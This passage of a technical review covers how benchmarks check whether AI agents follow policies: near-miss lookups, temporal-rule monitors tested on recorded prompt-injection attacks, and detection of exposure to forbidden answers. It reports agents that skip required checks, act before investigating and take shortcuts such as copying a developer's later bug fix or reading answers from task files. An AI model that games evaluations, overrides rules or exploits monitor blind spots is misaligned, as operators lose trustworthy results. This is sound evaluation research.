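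A combined score is attractive because it rewards neither recklessness nor inaction. Agent A gains nothing from the 25 right answers it got by breaking the rule, and agent C gets zero. Levy and colleagues give a similar reason for their measure, which penalises excessive caution as well as recklessness. A single number also makes it easy to rank agents or set a training target.

But agents with the same combined score can need different improvements. An agent with 35 right answers and no violations would tie with agent A. It would need to become more capable, whereas A already finds 60 answers and needs to stay within its permitted sources. Because *VAKRA* publishes combined scores, readers can also tell almost nothing about violation rates from its results.

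Success under policy is also unaffected by violations in runs that fail anyway. Agent A broke the rule in 15 of its wrong runs. If it had followed the rule in all 15 and still answered wrongly, its violation rate would have fallen from 40% to 25%, but its success under policy would have stayed at 35%. Those 15 violations matter as much to the owner of the personnel files as the 25 in runs with correct answers.

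Breaches also differ in cost. Suppose a right answer is worth $b$ to the operator and each run with a violation costs $c$. The value of each agent's 100 runs is then

$$\text{A: } 60b - 40c \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 45b - 10c.$$

B is worth more if and only if $c > b/2$. If the forbidden source is a public encyclopedia that the operator wants to avoid only to save time, $c$ may be close to zero and A is the better choice. If it is a set of medical records, $c$ may be hundreds of times $b$ and neither agent is fit for use. Success under policy is the same in both cases, because a violation cancels the credit for a right answer but adds no further penalty.

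Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their combined score disqualifies a run for any violation, however minor, and suggest weighting violations by risk. The severity weights in *PROBE* are one way to do this. But someone has to choose the weights, and enough right answers can make up for a serious breach if its weight is finite. For the worst breaches, an operator may prefer to set a maximum violation rate and reject any agent that exceeds it, whatever its accuracy.

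The designers of a public benchmark can't know how much each outcome matters to each operator, so it is probably best to rank agents by success under policy and publish the four counts for each type of rule alongside it. The benchmark already has the verdicts needed for these counts, so adding them takes almost no extra work.

### When the right result is to decline

Some tasks have no permitted solution, and the agent should say so. An agent that does nothing can appear to succeed on these tasks. For example, τ-bench includes requests such as changing a non-refundable ticket, for which the correct final state is an unchanged database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned only empty responses succeeded on 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

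Agent C's score of zero thus depends on the invented benchmark having no tasks that call for a refusal. If 38 of the 100 tasks had called for one and the scorer had accepted silence as a refusal, C's success under policy would have been 38%, above agent A's 35%. A combined score that gives no credit for inaction on ordinary tasks can therefore still reward it on refusal tasks.

Several stronger models scored below the empty agent in 2025. On the same 50 airline tasks, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 30% for GPT-5 and 16% for GPT-4.1, each running in a general-purpose agent. The comparison is rough because Zhu and colleagues used a different set-up. By 2026, according to Sierra, leading models routinely exceeded 80% on the older τ-bench domains, so the empty agent would score below them. But an average over all the tasks doesn't show whether a model identifies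 the requests it should refuse.

Im's analysis separates these cases with a program that checks, for each run, whether the task requires a database change and whether the agent made one. The program gets the first fact from the benchmark's reference solution and the second from the trace.

| | Agent changed the database | Agent did not change it |
|---|---|---|
| Task calls for a change | Correct action | Missed action |
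| Task calls for no change | Premature commitment | Correct refusal |

This program caught all 11 forbidden changes in the labelled sample without using a model, but it doesn't check what the agent changed. In 53 runs, the annotators disagreed with the agent's decision to change or leave the data, and the program caught only 24 of these. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent made a change when one was due but got the content or the timing wrong. The label "correct refusal" is also too easy to earn, since an agent that never replied would get it on every task that calls for no change.

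A benchmark can handle an agent that stays silent by requiring it to tell the user that it can't help, as *VAKRA* does. Benchmarks can also report tasks that call for a refusal separately from the rest, which shows whether an agent declines everything.

Rules on sources need a separate verdict on adherence even more than rules on changes do. A forbidden cancellation makes the result wrong, but an agent that is barred from the documents can still search and read them, then tell the user that no permitted source has the answer. That is the expected reply, so the breach appears only in the trace.

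### Repeated runs

The same agent can follow a rule in one run and break it in another, so some benchmarks run each task several times. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and Pass^k is the share on which all $k$ succeed. When Cao and colleagues counted only successes without violations, GPT-5 succeeded in at least one of four runs on 87% of retail tasks, but in all four on only 24%. Ye and colleagues report that when they made tools return errors, Pass^3 fell by up to 24 percentage points while Pass@3 stayed stable.

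Pass@k measures adherence poorly because it gives full credit to an agent that breaks the rule in every run but one. Most of the figures from *ST-WebAgentBench* have this weakness, since Levy and colleagues counted a task as a success if any of three attempts succeeded. When they required success and compliance in all three, the best agent scored only 5%.

For a harmful breach, the operator needs to know how likely it is to happen at least once. If an agent breaks the rule with probability $v$ in each run, and runs are independent, the probability of at least one breach in $k$ runs is

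$$1 - (1 - v)^k.$$

At a violation rate of 2%, a breach somewhere in 50 runs is more likely than not, with a probability of 64%.

Rare violations are also hard to rule out. If $n$ independent runs contain no violation, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. So 100 clean runs are compatible with a violation rate of almost 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

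Repeated runs of the same task aren't independent, though. In Cao and colleagues' retail results, GPT-5 succeeded without a violation in 58% of runs. If every task had been equally difficult, it would have done so in all four runs on about 11% of tasks, but it did so on 24%. Agents are consistently more likely to break rules on some tasks than on others. Im's 2,160 runs consist of 24 runs on each of 90 tasks, so Im calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs. The figure of 3,000 clean runs likewise assumes a new task each time. The same number of runs spread over ten tasks would show little about how the agent behaves on other tasks.

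## Checking the order of calls and the lookups a policy requires

Besides banning some actions, many policies require the agent to look something up before it acts. If an airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking, for example, the agent must check when the customer booked before cancelling. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) studies runs in which the agent skips such a lookup.

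In the main example from Rabinovich and colleagues at IBM, a customer says they made a booking this morning, gives the reservation number and asks to cancel. The agent cancels without opening the reservation. If the customer told the truth, the policy permits the cancellation and the database ends in the expected state, so the run passes final-state scoring. The researchers call this a near-miss because the outcome was right only by luck. The same agent might well have cancelled for a customer who lied.

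The paper's other example is a clinic's booking assistant. A patient gives a customer number and says they are a Gold member, which affects the price. According to the paper, virtually all agents then calculate the payment without looking up the membership, though it gives no figures.

The rule "no cancellation without an earlier lookup" is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, although it may seem to be a liveness property because it calls for something to happen. A cancellation with no lookup before it violates the rule, and looking up the reservation afterward doesn't repair the violation. A program can therefore check the rule as soon as the cancellation occurs.

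### Finding the missing lookup

Few policies list the lookups they require. Rabinovich and colleagues get the list from guard code, which ToolGuard generates from the written policy. If the guard has to read a reservation to decide whether a cancellation is allowed, the agent should have read it too. The method goes through each run as follows:

1. Find a call that changes the database, such as `cancel_reservation("123")`.
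2. Run that tool's guard code with the same arguments.
3. Note each read-only tool that the guard calls. The guard for the 24-hour rule calls `get_reservation_details("123")` to get the time of booking.
4. Search the trace before the change for the same lookup, or for another that supplied the same information.
5. If the search finds neither, record a near-miss.

In symbols, let $c_j$ be the call that changes the database and $L(c_j)$ the lookups that its guard makes. For each lookup $\ell$, let $E(\ell)$ be the set of calls that supply the same information, including $\ell$ itself. The change is adequately informed if and only if

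$$\forall \ell \in L(c_j)\;\; \exists i < j:\; c_i \in E(\ell).$$

The reported near-misses are changes that fail this test in runs that nevertheless end in the expected state.

Most of the difficulty is in $E(\ell)$, because an agent can often learn the same fact in several ways. A tool that lists all of a customer's reservations with full details also gives the time of booking. An agent can find out whether a flight is available by calling `get_flight_status` or by searching for direct flights. A check that accepted only the guard's own lookup would penalise agents that used another valid method. The customer's statement doesn't count, since it is what the agent should be checking.

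The method uses language models in two places. A model writes the guard code, so if it misreads or overlooks a clause, the list of lookups will be wrong. A model also helps search for equivalents, which Rabinovich and colleagues tried in two ways. In the first version, a model reads the earlier tool results for each lookup and decides whether they contain the information. In the second, a model writes a search program that people can inspect and correct before using it. Only the second version is a deterministic check in the sense used here.

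To compare the versions, one of the researchers labelled about 400 runs, half by Claude Sonnet 4 and half by Kimi K2.5. The researcher labelled 7% of each half as near-misses, or about 14 runs per agent. Precision in the table is the share of reported near-misses that were real, and recall is the share of real near-misses that the method found.

| Search method | Precision, Claude runs | Recall, Claude runs | Precision, Kimi runs | Recall, Kimi runs |
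|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program written by Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Program written by GPT-5.1-Codex | 41% | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 searches directly | 78% | 78% | 74% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex searches directly | 100% | 71% | 100% | 100% |

The program written by GPT-5.1-Codex often missed lookups that were in the trace, and it reported near-miss rates of 17% and 20% instead of 7%. The two programs disagree even though each one always gives the same verdict on the same trace.

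Rabinovich and colleagues used Claude's program for their main results. Its perfect score may overstate its accuracy, because the score depends on about 28 near-misses and one person's labels, and the researchers picked the method using the same runs. A method that misses about 10% of near-misses could still find 28 out of 28. The researchers also didn't label any runs by the other four models in the study.

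The published instructions for writing the search program could lead to two kinds of error. The model is instructed to use an earlier result even if it contains less information than the guard's lookup would return, so a record without the booking time might pass as a substitute. It is also instructed not to combine results, so an agent that pieced a fact together from two lookups could be wrongly flagged for a near-miss. Claude's program made neither error on the labelled runs.

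### How often agents skip the lookup

The main experiment used the 50 airline tasks from a corrected version of τ²-bench. Six models each attempted every task four times, for 200 runs per model, and GPT-4.1 played the customer. The near-miss counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Runs with a change to the database | Near-misses | Near-miss rate among these runs |
|---|---|---|---|
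| GPT-5 chat | 98 | 17 | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97 | 14 | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 12 | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 14 | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93 | 8 | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 144 | 12 | 8.4% |

The rates range from 8% to 17%. Im cites this study on hidden violations, but the rates are shares of runs, not of single calls. The ranking is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap even if the runs are treated as independent (11% to 26% for GPT-5 chat and 4% to 16% for GPT-OSS-120B).

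The denominator also makes some models look better than they are, because it must include failed runs, while a run counts as a near-miss only if it ends in the expected state. Qwen2.5-72B failed 61.1% of its runs, so at most 78 of its 144 runs with a change can have succeeded. Its 12 near-misses are therefore at least 15% of its successful runs with a change, not 8.4%. Rabinovich and colleagues advise caution with this model's rate for a related reason, since it changed the database far more often than the tasks required.

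A model can skip a required check and still reach the right final state, which counts as a near-miss. A model's rate of violations with a wrong final state doesn't predict its near-miss rate. GPT-5 chat had the lowest rate of such violations, at 12.0%, but the highest near-miss rate.

Most near-misses happened when the agent changed the flights on a reservation. The policy allows only flights with the status "available", but agents often didn't look it up. The lookup they missed most was `get_flight_status`, one of two tools that Rabinovich and colleagues added to the benchmark so that agents could make this check. In other cases, the agent charged or refunded the payment method stored in the old reservation without checking that it was still in the customer's account.

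### Whether the evidence was about the right object

An earlier lookup is weak support for an action if it concerned something else. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to refund a duplicate charge, C2. The agent reads another charge, C1, for $49.99, and then refunds $49.99 on C2. The amount may be correct, but the agent hasn't confirmed it, because it never read C2.

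Their benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases in fields such as customer service, healthcare and smart-home control. In 86 of them, the agent only judges a proposed action. In the other 570 it works with tools, and a program checks the trace afterward without a model judge. The program keeps what the researchers call an Evidence Ledger, which stores each established fact with the call it came from and the object and state it describes. If $\mathcal{R}(a)$ is the set of facts that the case requires for action $a$, then

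$$\text{Supported}(a) \iff \forall r \in \mathcal{R}(a),\; r \text{ is established before } a.$$

This test resembles the near-miss test, but a fact about C1 can't be used to establish a requirement about C2, and a record from before an update can't be used to establish the state after it. Lin and colleagues say *Near-Miss* only partly covers this point.

The evaluator also checks whether the agent correctly passed information from one step to the next. If a refund returns the identifier R42 and the next step is to notify the customer, the notification must contain R42. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol read all the required records, which included the identifier `cites_filtered_v3`, but then submitted `cset_filtered_61`. A check for missing lookups would not catch this error. Comparing arguments with earlier results shows whether the agent used the right value, but not whether the evidence influenced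 its decision. Lin and colleagues make no claim about what the model relied on internally.

They tested five models, each in two harnesses. In the 131 cases that call for a single action, agents acted before completing the required investigation in 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs where they attempted an action. Newer models still have this problem. Claude Opus 5 acted too early in 38.8% of these runs in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 45.8% in Codex. When agents waited until they had the evidence, they usually got the action right. Nine of the ten combinations of model and harness then succeeded in at least 93% of runs, and the tenth in 83.3%.

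These rates are much higher than the 8 to 17% in *Near-Miss*, but they include attempts that were wrong as well as those that happened to be right. The single-action cases also require about 6.5 lookups on average. At that number, an agent with a 7.6% chance of skipping each lookup, independently of the others, would act too early in 40% of runs.

An agent can also refuse a request without doing the lookups needed to justify the refusal. In 175 cases, the right response is to investigate and then do nothing. Agents took no action but stopped before finishing the investigation in 21.7% to 62.9% of these runs, depending on the model and harness. The near-miss method can't detect this because it starts from a call that changes the database, and these runs have no such call. An airline agent that refused every request without looking up any reservations would therefore have a near-miss rate of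 zero.

Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows why a program should look at what a lookup returned. They took 43 single-action cases and made one decisive record unavailable. Three combinations of model and harness still attempted the action in 46.5% to 53.5% of completed runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an attempt, the agent had called the tool that would normally supply the missing record. A check that asked only whether the agent had called this tool would have passed almost all of them. (The agent may have asked the tool for a different record, so this doesn't show that it saw the gap and ignored it.)

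The evaluator seems accurate. Reviewers examined 300 actions from recorded runs and disagreed with it on five. It had wrongly accepted three of these and wrongly rejected two. It also rejected all 50 test traces in which the researchers had replaced valid evidence with evidence about the wrong object or an outdated state. An earlier version rejected four valid traces because it mishandled dates, but the researchers fixed this before the main evaluation.

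But people still have to decide which facts an action requires. Annotators who independently reconstructed the requirements agreed 93.4% of the time on whether a requirement was necessary. The agent never sees the list of required facts, so some premature actions may reflect a disagreement about what was worth checking.

### Rules about earlier events

"Look up the booking before cancelling it" is a temporal rule, which means that the verdict on a call depends on what came before or comes after it. Another is "every deletion needs an earlier approval of the same object". In the notation of temporal logic, which Kekatos and colleagues use for their monitors, it reads

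$$\square\, \forall o\, \big(\text{delete}(o) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\, \text{approve}(o)\big).$$

The square means "at every point in the trace", and the diamond means "at some point up to now". In words, whenever the agent deletes an object $o$, the trace must already contain an approval of $o$.

A program can check this in a single pass. It keeps a set of approved objects, adds each object to the set when it is approved, and checks at every deletion whether the object is in the set. The table shows an invented run of four calls.

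| Call | Request | Approved so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_db("old memos")` | Nothing | Pass |
| 2 | `read("memo A")` | Nothing | Pass |
| 3 | `confirm_for_deletion("memo A")` | Memo A | Pass |
| 4 | `delete("memo B")` | Memo A | Violation |

If call 4 had deleted memo A, the run would have passed. If calls 3 and 4 had been swapped, the run would have failed even if both calls had named memo A, because the approval would have come after the deletion.

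This run uses the tools from a recorded attack in Kekatos and colleagues' data. The attack consists of a search, a read, a confirmation and a deletion. Their general-purpose rule ignores the calls' arguments and ties an approval only to the recording it appears in, so one confirmation covers every later deletion in the run, and the run in the table passes. The version with $o$ needs a trace that identifies the object in both the confirmation and the deletion.

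Even under the stricter formula, an approval never expires. A time limit fixes this if the trace has timestamps. With the condition $\blacklozenge_{[0,24]}$ and time in hours, an approval counts only if it is at most 24 hours old. Kekatos and colleagues tested a similar rule on a log they wrote themselves, using data exports that follow a consent. The monitor checked three exports that were identical apart from their timing. It passed one made 12 hours after the consent, flagged one made after 48 hours, and passed one that followed a new consent.

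Temporal rules can restrict reading as well as deleting. The retail policy in τ-bench requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turn this into a rule on `get_order_details`. Before that call, the trace must contain a successful `find_user_id_by_email`, and the customer it returned must own the order. In one test, a customer asked to return a camera, and an agent supervised by a model judge opened and disclosed the order without identifying her first.

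This is a forbidden-source rule whose list changes during the run. At the start, every order is in the forbidden set. When the identity lookup returns a customer, that customer's orders leave the set and all the others stay in it. If $F_i(q)$ is the set just before call $c_i$, the run adheres if and only if

$$S(c_i) \cap F_i(q) = \varnothing \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n.$$

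The checker can't compute $F_i(q)$ from the trace alone, because the trace doesn't show who owns an order until the agent has opened it. Kamath and colleagues' program therefore queries the database. In their published example, the policy lets the agent identify a customer by email or by name and postcode, but the printed rule accepts only the email lookup. Unless another rule covers the alternative, the program would stop an agent for using the name and postcode, even though the policy allows it.

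Without enforcement, conformance with such rules on τ-bench was 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5. Kamath and colleagues' system makes the model rewrite any call that would break a rule, which by design raises both figures to 100%.

Agents seem to get the order of calls wrong more often than the choice of tools or arguments. Elkoussy and Perez had seven models follow procedures of 2 to 50 calls to artificial arithmetic tools, and scored six aspects of each trace. The overall sequence of calls was the weakest aspect for every model, and the models passed between 11% and 69% of the checks on it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs but passed 15.3% of the sequence checks.

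Some of these violations may be harmless. Elkoussy and Perez derive their rules from one reference run per task, and they suspect that many failures come from models that issue several calls at once instead of one after another. If two calls don't depend on each other, their order may not matter. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by recording only real dependencies, and their evaluator accepted all 132 test traces in which they swapped independent actions. A written policy is usually closer to this approach. For example, it may require the agent to check the date before cancelling without specifying whether to check the date or the fare first.

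If the harness refuses a call that an agent makes before a required lookup, the agent can often do the lookup and try again. When Elkoussy and Perez blocked an offending call once and explained why, average compliance rose for five of the seven models. When they instead ended a run after repeated violations of the same rule, compliance fell for three models, which lost the chance to recover.

### Temporal rules on recorded attacks

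Kekatos and colleagues carried out the largest test of such rules on existing recordings. They divide policies into four classes by what a program needs to check whether an agent followed them.

| Class | What the program needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action-local | The current call | Never search the documents |
| Relational | Facts from earlier events | Pay only accounts that appear in earlier account data |
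| Metric | Facts from earlier events, with their times | Export data only within 24 hours of consent |
| Content-semantic | The meaning of free text | Don't give dangerous advice |

Once the program knows that a question is about movies, it can check the movie rule by looking at each action separately. The near-miss test depends on how actions relate to one another. This kind of monitor cannot decide whether an agent obeyed a policy that depends on the meaning of the content.

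The study uses five general rules, each of which requires an earlier approval for one type of risky action: destroying data, switching off a protection, moving money, sending information out, or operating a device or changing its settings. Kekatos and colleagues applied the rules to two collections of recorded attacks without running any agent. STAC contains chains of calls that look harmless one at a time but end in a harmful step. AgentDojo contains runs with text planted in the agent's data to redirect it, along with ordinary runs for comparison. The AgentDojo figures here are for GPT-4o.

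| Recordings | Flagged | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 | 483 | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 36 | 123 | 29.3% |

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, early enough to intervene. But a system that blocked every flagged call would also have interfered with more than a quarter of the harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking calls automatically.

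The detection rates provide little evidence about temporal rules themselves, because AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals and only six of the 483 STAC chains contain one. Without an approval in the trace, "every deletion needs an earlier approval" amounts to "never delete", which a list of keywords could enforce without checking the order of calls. The effect is clearest in the banking tasks, where the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because both attackers and users want to move money.

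If a trace is missing events, a check for a banned action can miss a violation but can't report a false one. A check for a required earlier event can make either error. For example, if a rule requires an approval or lookup before a deletion, a trace that omits the deletion can hide a violation, while one that omits the approval or lookup can make a compliant run look like a violation.

Rules did better when the traces contained the facts they needed. For the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the rule on moving money with one that fires only if the recipient hasn't appeared in earlier account data. The share of harmless runs flagged fell from 44.0% to 24.0%, though that is only a drop from 11 to 6 of 25 runs. The share of successful attacks flagged also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. Of 700 harmless banking runs across all the models in AgentDojo's recordings, the old rule flagged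 75 that the new one didn't. The new rule couldn't have flagged any additional runs, because it fires on a subset of the calls the old rule covers, so only the size of the improvement is informative.

Such a rule also has to tie each fact to the lookup that produced it, because planted text misled a version that didn't.

Kekatos and colleagues' monitor also made errors because it classified tools by keywords. The keyword "ack" matched Slack tools, so the monitor counted 595 calls such as `invite_user_to_slack` as approvals, and after each one no rule could raise an alarm for the rest of that run. The keyword "transaction" caused false alarms because it made the monitor treat tools that only list past transactions as if they moved money. Correcting these two faults and a similar one raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%.

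The results still depend on the classification. When the researchers kept the same temporal formulas but used hand-assigned types for the 54 tools they had labelled, detection rose to 79.9%, but the share of harmless runs flagged also rose, to 43.9%.

Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for every event so that such rules can be tested. The table groups the fields by purpose.

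| Fields | What they allow a program to check |
|---|---|
| Tool, action, object, recipient | What the agent did, and to what or whom |
| Actor, source, trust domain | Who acted, and whether the information came from a trusted place |
| Approval identifier | Which approval covers which action |
| Timestamp, session identifier | How old an approval is, and whether a contact was known before the session |
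| State before, state after | What the call changed |

Existing recordings usually contain the tool and the action, and sometimes the object and the recipient. None of the three collections the researchers examined has real timestamps or a structured record of state changes. The harness has the values of all twelve fields when the agent makes a call, so saving them would add little overhead.

The extra fields wouldn't be enough for AgentDojo, though, because its simulated user sends only one message, at the start of each run, and so can't approve anything the agent proposes later. In τ-bench the user stays in the conversation, and in 1,039 of 1,980 recorded runs the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed any data.

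## When forbidden information arrives through a permitted source

A rule about sources usually exists to control information, but the information can still reach the agent by an unexpected route. Suppose a rule forbids the agent to open Steven Spielberg's page in an online encyclopedia but permits web search and the film database. In run C, the agent searches the web, and one result shows the first sentence of the forbidden page, which gives his birthplace as Cincinnati. In run D, the agent opens the forbidden page, gets an empty response because the site is down, then finds the birthplace in the film database.

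| | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | `web_search("Spielberg early life")` | `open_page("encyclopedia/Spielberg")`, `get_person("Steven Spielberg")` |
| Agent requested the forbidden page | No | Yes |
| Agent saw the page's content | Yes | No |
| Verdict of a check on calls | Pass | Violation |

Both verdicts are right if the rule is about what the agent tries to do, but wrong if the rule is meant to keep the page's content away from the agent.

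The table distinguishes requests from exposure. The agent was exposed if forbidden content appeared in the text the harness showed it. The content influenced the agent if different content would have changed the agent's answer or how likely that answer was.

### Detecting exposure

A program can test for exposure if someone tells it what to look for. Let $r_i$ be the text that the agent received after call $i$, and $K(q)$ a list of strings that mark forbidden content for question $q$. The program reports exposure if and only if

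$$\exists i,\; \exists k \in K(q):\; k \text{ occurs in } r_i.$$

The check's accuracy depends heavily on which strings are listed. If "Cincinnati" is on the list, the check would wrongly flag a result about the city's baseball team but miss one that says "the seat of Hamilton County, Ohio". Searching for the address of the encyclopedia page is more precise, but it would miss copies of the text on other sites.

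*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this method on a benchmark of laboratory experiments. An agent gets the set-up of an experiment, such as 13 versions of a chemical reaction with different additives, and has to rank the versions by their measured results. The 100 public tasks come from 85 published papers, and the agent has web access for up to eight hours, so it could in principle look up the results. The instructions forbid the original paper, its data, any summary or copy of it, and the results of similar experiments. An agent that comes across forbidden results by accident must stop and record the step where it happened.

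The search and download tools log requests but don't block them. After the runs, a program scans every tool output for identifiers of the source paper: its DOI (a publication's permanent identifier), its ID numbers in two medical literature databases, all or most of its title, and the DOI or title of any preprint. The program flagged 110 of 1,300 runs, or 8.5%. No agent requested a source paper's DOI, so a check that looked for those DOIs in the agents' requests would have passed all 1,300 runs.

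A flag shows only that a tool returned an identifier. The agent may not have seen any measurements, since a search result or reference list can give only a paper's title. The detector can also miss real exposure, because a web page can quote a paper's results without naming the paper, and because the rule covers similar experiments in other papers, whose identifiers aren't on the detector's list.

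The agents' behaviour suggests that this gap matters. The detector flagged only one of the 100 main runs by GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning effort, but this agent stopped under the policy in 20 of 145 additional runs on 29 of the same tasks. It may have found results from similar experiments, or it may have been overcautious. One run in the study stopped on a task with unpublished results, so it can't have found those results online.

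Sugiura, Makino and Ishida (2026) used a model judge to look for exposure to prohibited answers in *JFinBench*, a benchmark of 321 questions from the 2026 editions of six Japanese finance exams. The exams' answer keys are public. In one setting, agents can use a terminal and the web, but the instructions prohibit answer keys and the model solutions that preparatory schools publish. The judge, GPT-6 Luna, read a shortened trace of each attempt. It checked whether the agent had opened the exam's answers, and whether the agent's final answer followed one that had appeared in a search snippet (the short extract shown under a search result).

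In 11,556 attempts with the Terminus-2 harness, the audit found eight cases, or 0.07%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for four, GLM 5.3 Flash for three and MiMo-V2.6-Flash for one. In all eight, a search snippet showed the answer, and the agent's final answer matched it. The judge also audited 24,196 attempts from a comparison of harnesses, but the published table of voided attempts covers only the Terminus-2 runs.

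The true number may be higher than eight. Luna received only the first 1,500 and last 500 characters of each tool output, so it couldn't find an answer in the middle of a long page. Model judges also miss leaks that they could have found. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, compared model judges with human graders on transcripts from several benchmarks. GPT-5.4 flagged 70% of the transcripts in which the human graders found that the agent had improper access to the answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 42%. If Luna missed leaks at similar rates, the true number would be 11 to 19, still less than 0.2% of attempts. This estimate is rough because Luna is a different model and had a narrower question.

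False alarms were also common. After adjusting for how they sampled the transcripts, Mohl and colleagues estimated that people would confirm 39% of GPT-5.4's flags and 62% of Sonnet's. The judges flagged almost every run on CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites, probably because finding hidden information is part of the task.

### What an exposed run should score

Tu and colleagues keep scientific scores separate from verdicts on compliance. The scoring program never receives the flags, and they didn't change any scores or exclude or rerun any runs because of an exposure. A flag isn't evidence that the agent used what it saw.

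They also tested whether exposure was associated with higher scores. Each task has a chance threshold, a score that only 5% of random rankings exceed. Of the 101 flagged runs with a score, 41% exceeded the threshold, compared with 42% of the unflagged runs on the same tasks. In a second comparison, which accounted for task difficulty and agent strength, flagged runs scored 0.053 higher than unflagged ones on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0.

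That difference may be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.001 to 0.112, but a permutation test, which shuffles the labels to see how often chance alone produces a gap that large, gave a P value of 0.094. Two agents accounted for most of the difference. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.203 higher in its eight flagged runs, and ByteDance's Doubao scored 0.128 higher in its 23, though neither result was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the 13 agents scored lower in flagged runs.

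Even if exposure caused the whole difference, it would hardly change the benchmark's results. Flagged runs make up 101 of the 1,155 scored runs, so an advantage of 0.053 in each would raise the overall average by about 0.005. Doubao's average would be about 0.03 too high, but the stronger and weaker groups of agents in the study differ by 0.14 to 0.29.

Sugiura and colleagues made the opposite choice and gave all eight attempts a score of 0 because the answer had reached the agent. They found no evidence that the agents had looked for answers. The search queries consisted of legal and accounting terms, sometimes with the wording of an answer option, and several agents had explicitly excluded answer pages from their searches.

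| | Tu and colleagues | Sugiura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden material | Source paper and results of similar experiments | Answer keys and published solutions |
| Checker | Program that searches for identifiers | Model judge that reads a shortened trace |
| What it reports | A tool output names the source paper | Agent opened the answers, or its answer matches one in a snippet |
| Cases | 110 of 1,300 runs | 8 of 11,556 attempts |
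| Effect on the score | None | Score becomes 0 |
| What an exposed agent must do | Stop and record the step | No stated duty to stop |

The difference in rates is weak evidence of which agents behaved better, because a paper's title is much easier to come across than an exam answer. The difference does help explain why the penalties differed, since voiding 110 runs would have punished many agents for seeing a citation, whereas each of the eight snippets contained the answer itself.

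If an exam score is meant to show that an agent can work out the answer, an attempt in which the answer appeared on screen can't show this, whether or not the agent was looking for it. Intent does matter when judging the agent's conduct, so a benchmark can void the score whenever the answer was exposed and count a violation only if the agent requested the answer key.

The rule in *JFinBench* probably voids some answers that the agents would have got right anyway. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 88.6% with Terminus-2, so its final answer would usually match the key even if it had never seen the key, and a match is weak evidence that the key influenced the answer. But given the number of questions in each exam, DeepSeek's four zeros under this rule cannot have lowered its overall score by as much as one percentage point.

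A different problem with the rule in *Science Prediction Universe* is that an agent can score lower by obeying it than by ignoring it. An agent that sees the forbidden results and continues keeps its score, while one that stops may have only a rough draft to submit, or nothing. Ten runs on the public tasks stopped under the rule without leaving a usable ranking. The scoring program gives such runs −1, although Tu and colleagues left them out of their main averages.

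Other agents that stopped submitted the candidates in the order the task listed them, which scores 0.030 on average. GPT-6.1 Sol submitted that order in 11 runs, and leaving out these runs would raise its average from 0.308 to 0.348. It may have stopped in some of them for reasons other than the policy. Still, training an agent on these scores would reward it for continuing after an exposure. This incentive would be weaker if agents that stopped could start again with the offending page removed.

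### Answers in the task's own files

Sometimes the forbidden information is in material that the agent has to use. Mohl and colleagues found this in CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published results by running the researchers' code. One task asks the agent to run three programs and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. GPT-5.4 found the labels in the plotting code and reported them without running the programs. That code was part of the task, so a check of which sources the agent used would have passed the run.

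They found a similar leak in SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in software projects. A project's version history, which the agent can read with an ordinary command, sometimes contained the fix a human developer had written later. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found such a fix for a bug in Django, a tool for building websites, and submitted an identical change, including the developer's comments.

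That run is unusual because a single trace provides strong evidence of influence. Two programmers might fix a bug in the same way, but they are unlikely to write the same comments by chance. Short answers rarely contain such arbitrary details. An agent that answers "Cincinnati" after seeing a snippet with that word may have used the snippet or may have already known the answer.

Benchmark designers can prevent these leaks by removing later versions from the project's history, or by asking for something that isn't written in the code. But they have to know about a leak first, and reading traces reveals it only if some agent has taken the shortcut. Mohl and colleagues suggest running agents designed to look for shortcuts, so that leaks show up in the traces.

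### The model's memory

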